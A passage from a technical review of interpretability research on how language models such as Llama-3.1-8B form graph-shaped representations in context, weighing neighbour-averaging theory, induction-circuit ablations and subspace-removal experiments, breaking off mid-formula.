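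*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) had already proved that every attention matrix acts as a low-pass filter, which erases high-frequency information. Researchers mostly treat this smoothing as a fault, called oversmoothing, because it makes tokens hard to tell apart in deep networks. However, *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) argues that as tokens become more alike, their vectors can also end up in an arrangement that helps with the task. In the older proofs, any difference between tokens counts as high frequency, so averaging should eventually remove the graph layout too. Yang and colleagues add that the differences that follow the graph disappear last, and that until then they make up nearly all of what PCA shows.

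### The alternating pattern

Neighbour attention alone would not produce the ring. The fifth harmonic alternates between 1 and −1 from word to word. Both neighbours of each word have the opposite value, so a layer of pure neighbour averaging flips all the signs and leaves the size unchanged. After five such layers, the first harmonic would shrink to 0.35 of its original size, while the fifth would keep its full size. A PCA plot would then mainly show the ten words split into two groups of five.

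A square grid has the same problem. If its words are coloured like a chessboard, every step of the walk goes from one colour to the other, so the pattern that assigns 1 to one colour and −1 to the other never fades under neighbour averaging. On a ring with an odd number of words, the two colours can't alternate all the way round, so all such patterns fade, though the sharpest ones fade slowly.

When a word also attends to itself, its own value cancels that of its neighbours, which removes the alternating pattern. They cancel exactly when the word and its neighbours each get half of the attention. A smaller self share also removes the pattern, but more slowly. If s is the self share of the attention that goes to self and neighbours together, each layer multiplies the pattern by 2s − 1. For the ring of ten, the alternating pattern decays faster than the first harmonic once s exceeds about 9%.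 For the four-by-four grid, with neighbours weighted by visits, the threshold is about 12%.

### Original meaning and leftover energy

Yang and colleagues' explanation of how a prompt suppresses a word's original meaning relies on the same damping. Suppose apple and orange sit exactly opposite each other on the food ring and share a "fruit" component that the other eight words lack, a simplification that ignores the other fruits. Apart from a constant, this component consists entirely of the second and fourth harmonics. In the worked example, five layers reduce the second harmonic to 12% of its size and the fourth to almost nothing, while the first harmonic, which separates apple from orange, keeps 61%. The similarity therefore fades faster than the difference in position, though it can still survive if it starts out strong enough, as the calendar circle does.

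Yang and colleagues also interpret the falling energy as a side effect of the averaging, rather than the search for a low-energy arrangement that Park and colleagues suspected. Sharp patterns have the most energy for their size, so the energy drops as they fade. It stays above zero as long as smooth patterns remain.

They checked this in Llama-3.1-8B by rescaling the words' vectors to the same total size at each layer. The overall energy fell across the layers, while the energy in the smoothest components rose. The same happens in the ring of ten, where the energy per unit of variance falls from 2.22 to 0.42 over five layers, while the part of this in the first harmonic rises from 0.08 to 0.37.

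Without the rescaling, the energy on the ring would drop to 1.6% of its starting value in five layers and approach zero as more layers were added, unless some other part of each layer restored the scale. But a longer prompt adds no layers, so the energy at any given layer should level off above zero as the context grows. This levelling off matches the curves that Park and colleagues measured, and explaining it doesn't require the floors that the energy theorem assumes.

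### The squeezed edges of the grid

Like Park and colleagues, Yang and colleagues attribute the narrow edges of Llama's grid to the walk visiting some words more often than others, but they argue that the effect arises in the attention step. A word that the walk visits often receives a larger share of its neighbours' attention, so the model works with a reweighted graph whose smooth patterns are slightly distorted.

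The paper gives no figures to show whether this distortion squeezes the edges, but they can be calculated. The table gives two ratios for each of three layouts of the four-by-four grid. The first is the width of the middle gap in an inner row divided by the width of an outer gap in the same row. The second is the length of an outer row divided by the length of an inner row.

| Layout | Middle gap ÷ outer gap | Outer row ÷ inner row |
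|---|---|---|
| Spectral embedding of the original graph | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Averaging, neighbours weighted by visits | 1.36 | 0.95 |
| Averaging, all neighbours weighted equally | 1.63 | 0.90 |

Averaging with visit weights pulls the corners inward, which the spectral embedding does not, but it spaces the columns slightly more evenly than the spectral embedding. Equal weights would squeeze the edges more on both measures. Visit weights reduce the squeeze because they make the frequently visited central words attend more to one another, which draws those words together and narrows the middle gap. The squeeze comes from averaging itself, because an outer word divides its attention among fewer neighbours than a central one.

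Equal weights are also plausible in a real model. In a long walk, each of a word's neighbours precedes it equally often, so a previous-token head averages them equally over many occurrences. If Llama's edges are narrower than those of the spectral embedding, as Yang and colleagues observed, equal weights fit that result better than their own weights do. Measuring the two ratios in Llama's layout would help settle which kind of averaging produces it.

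### The comparison with Llama and the noise test

To test the predicted layout, Yang and colleagues repeated the grid experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with a longer prompt and averaged the vectors at positions 2,360 to 2,560. They plotted the first two principal components next to the eigenvectors of the original graph and those of M, and judged by eye that the prediction from M aligned closely with Llama's layout. All three plots are recognizable grids, so the match is much stronger evidence for a smooth layout in general than for the particular weights in M.

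Their other experiment tested a new prediction, that if averaging suppresses sharp patterns, a model should tolerate errors that have no consistent place on the graph. They generated walks in which each step had a 1% chance of jumping to a word chosen at random from the whole vocabulary. They counted moves between non-neighbours in the last 500 tokens, both in the prompt and in the model's predictions. As the context grew, the rate in the prompt stayed constant, while the rate in the predictions fell until every predicted move was valid.

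The prediction is sound for the layout. On a ring, random jumps add a little averaging over all the words, which shrinks every harmonic's neighbour average by the same 1% without changing the harmonic's shape. In the worked example, the first harmonic's multiplier would fall only from 0.905 to 0.900.

But the experiment measured predictions, and the theory contains no step that turns vectors into predictions. A model could also pass this test by copying, which means looking up what had followed the current word and choosing the most frequent successor. On a sixteen-word grid, 1% jumps put about four invalid moves into 500 tokens. A word with three neighbours is followed by each of them about a third of the time, and by any particular wrong word about once in 1,600 occurrences. A copying model would therefore soon stop making mistakes, with or without a layout. Repeated errors would be a harder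 test. If the walk kept jumping between the same two distant words, a copying model should learn the jump as a real edge, while a model that relied on a smooth layout should take longer to do so.

### How realistic the attention patterns are

Yang and colleagues openly assume their attention patterns and do not try to explain why a model would have them. Neighbour attention is a large assumption, because a head that attends only to graph neighbours already reflects the graph. Taken literally, the definition requires this from the start of the walk, before the prompt has revealed any edges. The theory therefore explains how a network that can find neighbours comes to arrange all the words like the graph, including words that never appear side by side, but not how the network finds those neighbours.

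To check the assumption, they measured attention in Llama during graph tracing. Self, neighbour and first-token connections together received just over 72% of the attention. They left out the any-word connection, which covers every position and would have brought the total to 100% for any attention pattern.

Much of the 72% may have nothing to do with the graph. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined attention sinks, tokens that attract much attention but carry little meaning. On 170 ordinary prompts, 46% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, so the first token received at least 37% of all attention from those heads alone. If the same holds during graph tracing, self and neighbour connections receive at most about 35%.

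Some of that would also occur by chance. On a sixteen-word grid, a head that spread its attention evenly over the walk would give 28% to the current word and its neighbours. If 37% of attention goes to the first token and the rest is spread evenly, the three kinds of connection would cover about 55%. The measured 72% is higher, so some heads probably follow the graph, but the margin over chance is far smaller than the 72% suggests. A breakdown by connection type and by head would be more informative.

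Barbero and colleagues also argue that models learn these sinks to keep their token vectors from blending together, since a head that attends to the first token adds very little to the current vector. They found stronger sinks in larger models of the same family, and at 405 billion parameters, 78% of heads met the 80% threshold. If their explanation is right, training limits the same mixing that produces the layout, so one can't assume that every layer contributes a full round of averaging.

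Previous-token heads only partly fit the assumed patterns. The preceding word in a walk is always a neighbour, so their attention counts towards the 72%. But they attend to one neighbour at a time rather than all of them, so their output depends on which word came just before. In Llama, a word's vectors form separate clusters according to the preceding word, even near the end of a 1,400-token prompt, whereas under the first theorem they would all converge to one point. The mean word representation can still follow the averaging formula, because taking the mean over many occurrences of a word also averages over the neighbours that preceded it. In that case, part of the convergence comes from the researcher's calculation rather than the model.

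### Residual connections and the limits of the proof

The main model has no residual connections, so each layer replaces the vectors instead of adding to them. Yang and colleagues put the residual connection back by adding 1 to the self weight α. Every word then keeps a large share of its own vector, which rules out the alternating pattern. In the ring example, the multipliers for the first two harmonics become 1.90 and 1.65, so smoothing is slower and takes about twelve layers to separate them as much as five did before. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also lists residual connections among the factors that slow the collapse of token vectors without preventing it.

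Because residual connections slow the smoothing, the other operations in a layer can cancel it more easily. Without residual connections, those operations would have to favour the second harmonic over the first by 38% to cancel the smoothing, but with them 15% is enough. Yang and colleagues show that invertible linear maps, and chains of them, satisfy the kind of bound they need. However, the feed-forward part of Llama is nonlinear, and they did not measure its effect on the patterns.

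A more basic difficulty is that adding 1 to α ignores possible sign changes from W, the matrix that each head applies to what it reads. Without residual connections, W can be treated as part of the function that follows the attention step. With them, the word's own vector bypasses W while the neighbours' average passes through it, and W may reverse the average's sign along some directions. A layer that subtracts half of the neighbours' average multiplies the first harmonic by 0.60 and the alternating pattern by 1.5, which makes the words less like their neighbours.

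Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, proved that this can happen in graph neural networks, which average over a graph that they receive as input. With a residual connection and strong enough negative eigenvalues in the weight matrix, the sharpest pattern dominates. On a graph that can be coloured like a chessboard, the sharpest pattern is the alternating one. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, reached a similar result for a simplified transformer with fixed attention. Smoothing always dominates without residual connections, but with them the outcome depends on the weights. In the trained models they measured, representations became smoother with depth in four image models trained on ImageNet, became less smooth in a small image model trained on other images, and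 fluctuated in a BERT-style language model.

So Yang and colleagues' main theorem omits the component that makes the outcome uncertain. Llama's clear layouts suggest that smoothing dominates in that model. Explaining why its weights lead to smoothing would require an analysis of training, which Yang and colleagues name as the next step for the theory.

The guarantee also requires prompts far longer than those used in practice. The second theorem has to let context length go to infinity before depth, because the error bound can grow by a constant factor in every layer. If that factor were only 2, the bound would grow about four billion times over 32 layers, and the prompt would need more than 10¹⁹ tokens to offset that growth. Real errors are presumably much smaller than the bound, but the proof guarantees nothing at 1,400 tokens, so evidence for the mechanism at that length has to come from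 experiments.

Lepori and colleagues observed a late collapse of OLMo-2's layout, which does not fit steady convergence. If the attention patterns stay as assumed, a longer context should only bring the vectors closer to their final positions. Either OLMo-2's attention patterns must have changed, or something outside the theory disturbed the vectors.

Another hard case has two graphs over the same words. Kowalyshyn and colleagues alternated 100-token stretches of walks on a grid and a ring, using the same sixteen words for both. With equal amounts of each, they found both the grid and the ring in Llama's vectors, in different principal components. In the theory, attention depends only on the current word, so the two graphs would merge into one, with a single set of smooth patterns. Some of these patterns might resemble the grid and others the ring. Comparing Llama's components with the eigenvectors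 could test this, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues list that comparison among their next steps.

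## Early 2026: copying heads as a simpler explanation

The averaging theory assumes attention that finds a word's neighbours but does not explain how that attention arises. Induction heads are an obvious candidate for its source, because everything they look up in a random walk is a neighbour of the current word. But a model with working induction circuits can already continue the walk, so it may not need a map of the graph. Andy Arditi argued this in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post for the ICLR 2026 blog track that also appeared on LessWrong in March 2026.

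Park and colleagues had suggested that Llama first rearranges its vectors to match the graph and then uses the arrangement to predict. In Arditi's account, induction circuits make the predictions by repeating word pairs from earlier in the walk. The previous-token heads in these circuits also mix each word's vector with a neighbour's, and the arrangement is a by-product of this mixing. In the conference abstract, Arditi wrote that performance on the task can be "fully explained by induction circuits".

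### Finding the copying heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer. To find the ones that copy, Arditi used a test from Olsson and colleagues. The test sequence is 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. With four tokens instead of 32, it would be A B C D A B C D. At the second B, an induction head should attend to the first C, because C followed B the first time. A previous-token head should attend to the A just before it.

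A head's induction score is its average attention, over the second half of the sequence, to the token after the current token's first occurrence. Its previous-token score is its average attention to the preceding position over the whole sequence. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.02 for induction and 0.06 for the previous token. Arditi averaged the scores over 32 such sequences and ranked all 1,024 heads separately by each score.

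*What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses the same kind of test and points out that, with random tokens, the scores do not depend on what the token vectors encode. The test contains no graph, so Arditi did not select heads for their importance to graph tracing, which makes the later ablations more convincing. However, the scores measure where a head attends, not what it outputs, and a ranking does not show how many heads fit the description. *What Survives the Reset* counts only heads that score above 0.3 for induction or 0.5 for previous-token attention. Arditi set no threshold, so the lower-ranked heads in each list may follow the pattern only weakly.

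### Switching the heads off

Arditi then ran Llama on 1,400-token walks over the sixteen-word grid while zeroing the output of the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads in one list. He averaged the accuracies over sixteen walks, one from each starting word. As a control, he zeroed four different sets of random heads that were in neither list's top 32.

| Heads switched off | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
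| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Switching off two previous-token heads lowers accuracy by at least 0.30, compared with 0.05 for 32 random heads. The small drop for random heads shows that setting heads' outputs to zero does not by itself cause a large loss, though it can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the heads' usual function. The control would be stricter if the random heads came from the same layers as the previous-token heads and normally wrote outputs of similar size.

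Accuracy is lower without the top induction heads but keeps rising as the context grows, whereas it levels off without the top previous-token heads. This makes sense if many induction heads depend on a few previous-token heads. Lower-ranked induction heads can take over some of the copying, but no induction head can find the right positions unless something has marked each position with the word before it.

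With the top 32 induction heads ablated, accuracy is still 0.40, about twice what guessing among the sixteen words would give. Weaker induction heads might account for this, but a model with intact previous-token heads could also score well without induction by naming the word before the current one, which is always a valid answer. The ablations therefore show that copying heads are necessary for high accuracy, but not that they fully explain it.

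In the plots, the mean word representations at layer 26 still form a recognizable grid when the top 32 induction heads are switched off, but not when the top 32 previous-token heads are. Llama predicts poorly without those induction heads even though the grid remains, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions.

The layout may still be useful, because the missing induction heads might be the ones that use it. Switching off the previous-token heads can't settle the question either, because that should destroy both the layout and the accuracy whether the layout is a by-product or a map that these heads build and later heads use. Separating the two accounts requires removing the layout while leaving the heads in place, as jackransome did later in March.

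### A grid from random vectors

To show that mixing can produce a layout, Arditi built a toy model without any text, training or attention. Each of the sixteen places on the grid gets a random vector eᵢ with 4,096 entries, as in Llama. A PCA plot of these vectors is a shapeless cloud. Arditi then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σⱼ eⱼ, with the sum over the words j in N(i),

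where N(i) is the set of word i's neighbours and |N(i)| is their number. After this single step, a PCA plot of the new vectors shows a clear four-by-four grid.

The formula models a word's mean representation. Each time the word occurs, previous-token heads add one of its neighbours to its representation, and averaging over the occurrences gives an even mixture of those neighbours.

Arditi demonstrates the result with a plot, but the reason for it can be worked out from the distances. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to one another and have nearly the same length. If that length is 1, every pair of words starts with a squared distance of 2. On Park and colleagues' grid, mixing turns the vectors for "apple" and "house" into

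apple + ½ bird + ½ house, and house + ⅓ apple + ⅓ milk + ⅓ box.

Each vector now contains part of the other, which reduces their squared distance to 1.17. "Apple" and "milk" are two steps apart and have two neighbours in common, "bird" and "house". Their vectors both contain parts of those neighbours, but only in small amounts, and their squared distance is 2.25. "Apple" and "phone", in opposite corners, share nothing, and their squared distance is 3. The table gives the averages for the whole grid.

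| Steps between two words | Number of pairs | Squared distance before mixing | Squared distance after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 34 | 2 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 32 | 2 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 |

When two words are three or more steps apart, their averages include none of the same words. The slight rise in the last few rows occurs only because corner and edge words average over fewer neighbours, so their vectors are longer. In the full space, mixing therefore separates near words from far ones but barely distinguishes three steps from six.

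PCA turns this local information into a map of the whole grid. As in the theory of Yang and colleagues, averaging over neighbours favours patterns that change gradually across the graph. After mixing, the strongest patterns are gradual changes from left to right and from top to bottom, which PCA uses as the axes of the plot. If the original vectors are exactly at right angles, these two patterns account for 37% of the variance after mixing, compared with 13% for any two patterns before. The normalized energy falls from 0.20, the chance level, to 0.11.

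The toy model produces a grid-shaped plot even though each of its vectors contains only a word and its immediate neighbours. Such a plot had seemed to require a model that combines many observed pairs into a larger structure, but here that structure appears only in the analysis. Kowalyshyn and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that if induction were a sufficient explanation, no coherent graph structure should emerge in the residual stream. The toy model contradicts that prediction, so a layout alone is not evidence against copying.

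Distances in the full space could show whether Llama does more than one round of mixing. If its vectors for words six steps apart are much farther apart than those for words three steps apart, one round can't be the whole explanation, but repeated rounds over several layers could be.

### Why neighbours end up together

Another argument for mixing, not in Arditi's post, is that two adjacent words on a square grid never have a valid successor in common. "Apple" can lead to "bird" or "house", while "bird" can lead to "apple", "milk" or "car". If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every step changes colour, so adjacent words have successors of opposite colours.

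The words with the most similar successors are two steps apart. Both "apple" and "milk", for example, can be followed by "bird" or "house". If Llama arranged the words only by what may come next, there would be a reason to put "apple" near "milk" but none to put it near "bird". Mixing puts "apple" near "bird" whether or not this helps with prediction. The same reasoning applies to all of Park and colleagues' graphs, because two adjacent words can share a successor only if they belong to a triangle, and neither the rings nor the hexagonal lattice contains triangles.

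Llama might predict by proximity, favouring the words whose vectors lie closest to the current word's. Keeping neighbours together would then help it do so. But it would also need to exclude the current word itself, which is the closest of all, and Arditi's ablations show that the grid doesn't yield accurate predictions once the induction heads are removed. The argument makes mixing the more natural explanation of the layout's shape, but it doesn't rule out a mechanism that uses the layout after mixing has produced it.

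### From the toy model to real heads

The toy model describes averages, but the mixing hypothesis also predicts that the vector at a single position reflects the current word and the one before it. Arditi's plot of single vectors fits this prediction. For example, where "math" followed "plane", the vectors tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a similar combination in a small trained transformer. The first attention step stored each state with the one before it. The second step used these pairs to find every state that had followed the current one and estimate how likely each was to come next.

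Induction heads rely on the stored previous word, so the mixing is a working part of the circuit. The grid can still be called a by-product, because it plots averages over all of a word's occurrences, which the circuit does not need.

However, simple addition can't exactly describe what Llama does. "Plane" plus "math" gives the same vector whether the walk went from "plane" to "math" or the reverse, but Llama has to distinguish the current word from the previous one. An induction head also has to distinguish positions that follow "plane" from positions that hold "plane". Previous-token heads must therefore write the earlier word in a form that differs from the word's own vector.

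Arditi acknowledges a related limitation, that a real head multiplies what it reads by a low-rank matrix before adding it. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head can pass on at most 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so no single head can add an unchanged copy of a vector. The toy model also has only one mixing step, whereas Llama has many heads and layers, with other operations between them.

The choice of directions could change the layout completely. Suppose the heads write the previous word in directions separate from those of the words' own vectors, but otherwise preserve lengths and angles. Adjacent words then share nothing, because the copy of "bird" in "apple" does not resemble the vector for "bird". The squared distance from "apple" is 2.83 to its neighbour "house", but only 2.25 to "milk", which is not a neighbour. The first principal component splits the words into two groups of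 eight, like the two colours of a chessboard, instead of spreading them across a grid.

The toy model can avoid this without an exact copy. If the copied vector has the same length as the original, a cosine of a little over 0.1 between them is enough to make the grid stronger than the chessboard. The vectors that lie between "plane" and "math" suggest that the copies Llama's heads write overlap somewhat with the originals. Arditi did not measure this overlap directly. Measuring it for the strongest previous-token heads would be a good test of whether they can produce the layout.

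### Other graphs and the late appearance of the grid

Arditi tested only the four-by-four grid, where copying pairs is enough to predict the next word, and notes that changes in representation may matter more in other tasks. The mixing explanation can be extended to the ring of ten foods. Park and colleagues used random pairs there, so the preceding word is a neighbour only about half of the time and otherwise can be any of the ten words. Averaged over many occurrences, those unrelated words add the same vector to every word's mean, and PCA subtracts that vector. The remaining mixing is half as strong as on a walk, but in the toy model it still raises the share of variance in the ring's two main patterns from 22% to 44%. A ring should therefore appear, though less cleanly than with a continuous walk.

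The timing is harder to explain. Previous-token heads work from the start of a prompt, so Arditi concedes that mixing alone should produce the grid earlier than it appears. Park and colleagues pooled sixteen walks, so after 50 tokens each neighbour has preceded the word about sixteen times on average. That should be enough for the averages to match the toy formula closely, yet the grid became clearer between 200 and 1,400 tokens.

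Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues may give a fuller account, since it includes convergence over the context as well as across layers. But Yang and colleagues describe the attention they assume as a generalized form of induction heads, and the grid survived when Arditi ablated the 32 strongest induction heads. The previous-token heads, which the grid does need, look back one position however long the prompt is. Some other part of Llama may make better use of their output as the context grows, or the weaker induction heads may do more of the averaging than their scores indicate. Repeating the ablations at 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens and comparing the layouts would help identify what changes.

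## Spring 2026: does the layout affect the next word?

To test directly whether Llama uses the layout, researchers can change the layout without changing the attention heads. Park and colleagues ran a small test of this kind for their original paper, and other researchers ran their own between March and May 2026.

The results bear on three positions. Park and colleagues held that the rearrangement of the vectors "allows the model to perform well". Arditi argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model performs the task by copying and that the layout is a by-product. The third position, which gained support during the spring, is that copying and the layout both contribute.

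If the layout drives prediction, moving a word within it should change the predicted next word, and erasing the layout should remove most of the accuracy. Neither change should matter much if the layout is purely a by-product. But the layout consists of differences between the words' own vectors, so moving "apple" also makes its vector more like another word's. An induction head uses that vector to find earlier occurrences of "apple" and copy the word that followed. Moving "apple" can therefore change the prediction even if the model is copying rather than using the layout as a map.

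### Moving a word across the layout

Suppose a walk on the four-by-four grid has reached "apple", in one corner, and the target is "phone", in the opposite corner. Park and colleagues took the vector for this last "apple" and replaced only its coordinates along the first two principal components, using those of the average "phone" vector from the last 200 tokens. They counted a success if the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of "phone", here "mango" or "code". They used 1,000 random contexts and moved the last word to every other node in turn.

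| Change to the last word's vector | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Three components moved | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The success rate without any intervention is above zero because words two steps apart share neighbours. Even a model that always predicted a correct neighbour of the current word would score about 0.14 on the grid. The intervention raises the rate to three or four times the control level on the ring and grid. It also has a clear effect on the lattice, but most top predictions there are still wrong for the target.

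The other lattice scores contain an error. As printed, with two components moved, the target's neighbours get 69% of the probability but appear in the top three predictions in only 32% of cases. A word on this lattice has at most three neighbours, so the two figures can't both be right. The two columns were probably swapped.

This experiment rules out the strictest version of the by-product view, in which no later step uses the directions that contain the layout. It provides weaker evidence that the model uses them as a map. In Arditi's toy model, the two components that show the grid account for 37% of the variance among the words, so changing them replaces a good part of what distinguishes "apple" from "phone". A later induction head could then search partly for earlier occurrences of "phone" and retrieve "mango" and "code". In a late layer, the vector also contains much of the prediction,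 so the change might insert part of the answer for "phone".

The gain from a third component fits this explanation. Two coordinates are enough to specify a place on a flat grid, yet moving a third component as well raised the success rate from 0.57 to 0.68. The third component might also carry information about position, so the gain doesn't confirm the explanation. A useful control would be to move two later components that don't show the grid but change the vector by a similar amount. Park and colleagues called their method rudimentary and claimed only that the components have "some" causal role.

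### Straighter paths

In January 2026, Hosseini, Li and colleagues reported a comparison that seemed to be evidence against copying (*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*). They gave Google's Gemma-2-27B random walks of up to 1,024 tokens on a six-by-six grid of words. They inserted a five-word test path into each prompt, within either the first 64 tokens or the last 64. The path was a valid walk, but no four-word part of it had occurred in the context. In a third condition, the same path had appeared once near the start of a long prompt.

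Hosseini and colleagues compared the logits of neighbours and non-neighbours at each step of the path. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The two groups had similar logits early in the prompt, but the neighbours' logits were clearly higher late in the prompt. Whether the path had appeared before made a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations. They concluded that the model uses a learned representation of the graph rather than relying solely on copying.

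Copying from pairs also predicts the small effect of repetition. The six-by-six grid has 60 edges, or 120 ordered pairs of neighbours, so a walk of about 1,000 steps contains each pair roughly eight times. Repeating the test path adds one more example of each of its four pairs. The test excluded repeated strings of four words, but an induction circuit needs only a repeated pair. The result therefore counts against the idea that the model recalls whole stretches of the walk, which is a different mechanism from the one Arditi proposed.

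Hosseini and colleagues also measured how straight a path the model's vectors trace as it reads the test words. They took the step from each vector to the next and measured the angle between consecutive steps, which is zero on a straight path. Earlier work had found that language models straighten the paths of ordinary sentences in their middle layers, perhaps because a model can predict the next point on a straight path by extending the line. On the grid, the paths in layers 15 to 25 were straighter late in the prompt than early, by 0.75 standard deviations. Again, it made no noticeable difference whether the model had seen the path before.

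Away from the edges of a square grid, a random walk continues in the same direction only about a quarter of the time, so extending the line would be a poor way to predict it. The straightening may instead follow from the layout. If the word vectors were unrelated and equal in length, the angle between consecutive steps would be 180 degrees when the walk returns to the previous word and 120 otherwise, for an average of 135. If the vectors formed a perfectly flat and even grid, the angle would be 0 degrees when the walk goes straight, 90 when it turns and 180 when it steps back, for an average of 90. A layout that becomes clearer with context should therefore straighten the paths whether or not the model uses the layout to predict the next word.

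Across five context lengths, straightness rose with the neighbours' logits, with a correlation of 0.99, but two quantities that both rise with context can easily correlate over five points. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the vectors. They also found that straightening does not accompany every kind of in-context learning. When the model learned from examples to name countries' capitals, the paths through its correct answers did not become straighter with more examples.

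### Transitions that the prompt never showed

Their second task is harder to solve by copying. The walk moves over a four-by-four grid of hidden nodes, and each node has four words of similar meaning, such as animals or foods. At every step the model sees one of the current node's four words, chosen at random. Hosseini and colleagues left certain word pairs out of the prompt even though their nodes were neighbours, then included those pairs in the test path. For example, the animal node might be next to the food node, but "dog" would never come directly before "bread" in the prompt.

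Gemma still favoured valid neighbours at these unseen transitions. The separation was 2.2 standard deviations better than early in the prompt, but 0.78 worse than for ordinary transitions late in the prompt. An induction circuit that matches only the exact word can't account for a correct prediction of "bread" after "dog", because that pair has not appeared earlier in the prompt.

A looser kind of copying could predict pairs that never occurred in the prompt. If "bread" had followed "cat", a head that matches words by meaning could treat "dog" as similar to "cat" and retrieve "bread". The four words at each node had related meanings, so the model's pretrained vectors already provided the groups it needed to generalize. Some of the measured success may also have come from pairs that did occur. Hosseini and colleagues define success by the combined logits of all valid neighbours, so if they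 applied that score here, it would include foods that had followed "dog" in the prompt.

Exact pair-copying therefore can't fully explain performance on this task, unless those other pairs explain the score. The result doesn't show that the grid-shaped layout supplies the missing transitions. Repeating the experiment with four unrelated words at each node would remove the help from pretrained meaning, so a good score would be stronger evidence that the model had inferred the hidden graph.

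### Removing the layout

In March 2026, the blogger jackransome erased the layout from Llama-3.1-8B's vectors. To find the directions to remove, jackransome ran ten walks with the same words in the same places and took the first two principal components from each. In a second PCA, on these twenty directions, three components captured 93.3% of the variation. While the model processed ten prompts of 1,500 tokens, jackransome removed the three-dimensional subspace these components span or, as a control, a random three-dimensional subspace.

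| Removed | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| Layout subspace | 69.5% |
| Top 32 copying heads | 28% |
| Top 32 copying heads and layout subspace | 20% |

A loss of 20 points is large for three directions out of 4,096, but most of the model's ability remains. Guessing among the sixteen words without using the graph would score about 20% on a long walk, so the ablation removes a little under 30% of the model's gain over guessing. jackransome suggested that other subspaces might contain similar layouts, or that the layout has dimensions that the ablation missed. The remaining accuracy could also come from copying that does not depend on these directions.

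The random control is too weak to show that the effect comes from the shape of the layout. Three random directions contain on average less than 0.1% of a vector's variation, while the layout subspace contains the directions along which the words differ most. Removing that subspace makes the words harder for later heads to tell apart, which would also impair copying. A better control would remove other directions with as much variation between words but no recognizable grid.

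jackransome also compared the loss with the effect of removing heads. Switching off the top two copying heads and removing the subspace together did more damage than either alone, and the losses seemed to add up. The blogger concluded that these heads do something besides building the layout, and that something besides these heads helps to build it. With 32 heads off, however, accuracy was already within about 8 points of guessing. Removing the subspace could hardly have cost more than it did, so this comparison can't show whether the two losses are independent.

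The interpretation also depends on jackransome's inexact claim that removing induction heads in Arditi's experiment destroyed both the accuracy and the geometry. Arditi found that the grid survived the removal of the 32 strongest induction heads and broke down only when the previous-token heads were removed. Previous-token heads also do the neighbour mixing, as jackransome correctly says elsewhere in the post.

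The accuracies suggest that jackransome's "copy heads" were previous-token heads. The post cites a fall to 55% for the top two, in line with Arditi's result of below 60% for previous-token heads. The 28% for the top 32 is close to Arditi's 30% for previous-token heads and well below the 40% for induction heads. If the copy heads were previous-token heads, most of the layout should already have been gone before jackransome removed the subspace in the last row of the table. The final 8 points would then come from something else in the subspace's three directions, such as information about which word the model had just read.

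The post's main finding doesn't depend on this correction. With all heads active, Llama predicts worse without the layout's directions, so Arditi's account is incomplete if it implies that these directions have no effect. Arditi could still be right that induction heads make the predictions, provided they use these directions to recognize words.

### A model of belief

Kowalyshyn and colleagues approached the question in May 2026 by asking whether Llama behaves like a reasoner that gradually becomes convinced of a hypothesis. They adapted a formula that Bigelow and colleagues had developed for a different task, in which models learned from examples to answer as a given persona. In the original formula, the log-odds that the model has adopted the persona are

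am + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's initial leaning, which is negative if the starting probability is below one half, and N is the number of examples. The constant γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. The term am is the effect of steering, adding a fixed vector to the model's activations with strength m. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turns the log-odds into a probability.

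If b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the log-odds reach zero after 36 examples, since √36 = 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples. Moderate steering can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed, and the model's behaviour can change quickly near where the log-odds cross zero, even though the evidence accumulates smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the formula's predictions and the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at steering strengths they had left out of the fit.

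Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe that paper as evidence that belief updating and induction circuits both contribute. But the "dual nature" in its title refers to two ways of changing a model's belief, prompting and steering. A good fit doesn't show which mechanism is responsible either, because a copying circuit that needs several examples of a pair could produce a similar curve.

For graph tracing, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used their prompts that alternate between a sixteen-word grid and a sixteen-word ring, and varied the share that came from the ring. They then fitted an accuracy curve for each graph, with a starting leaning that depends on the graph's complexity:

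b(graph) = b₀ − λC(graph).

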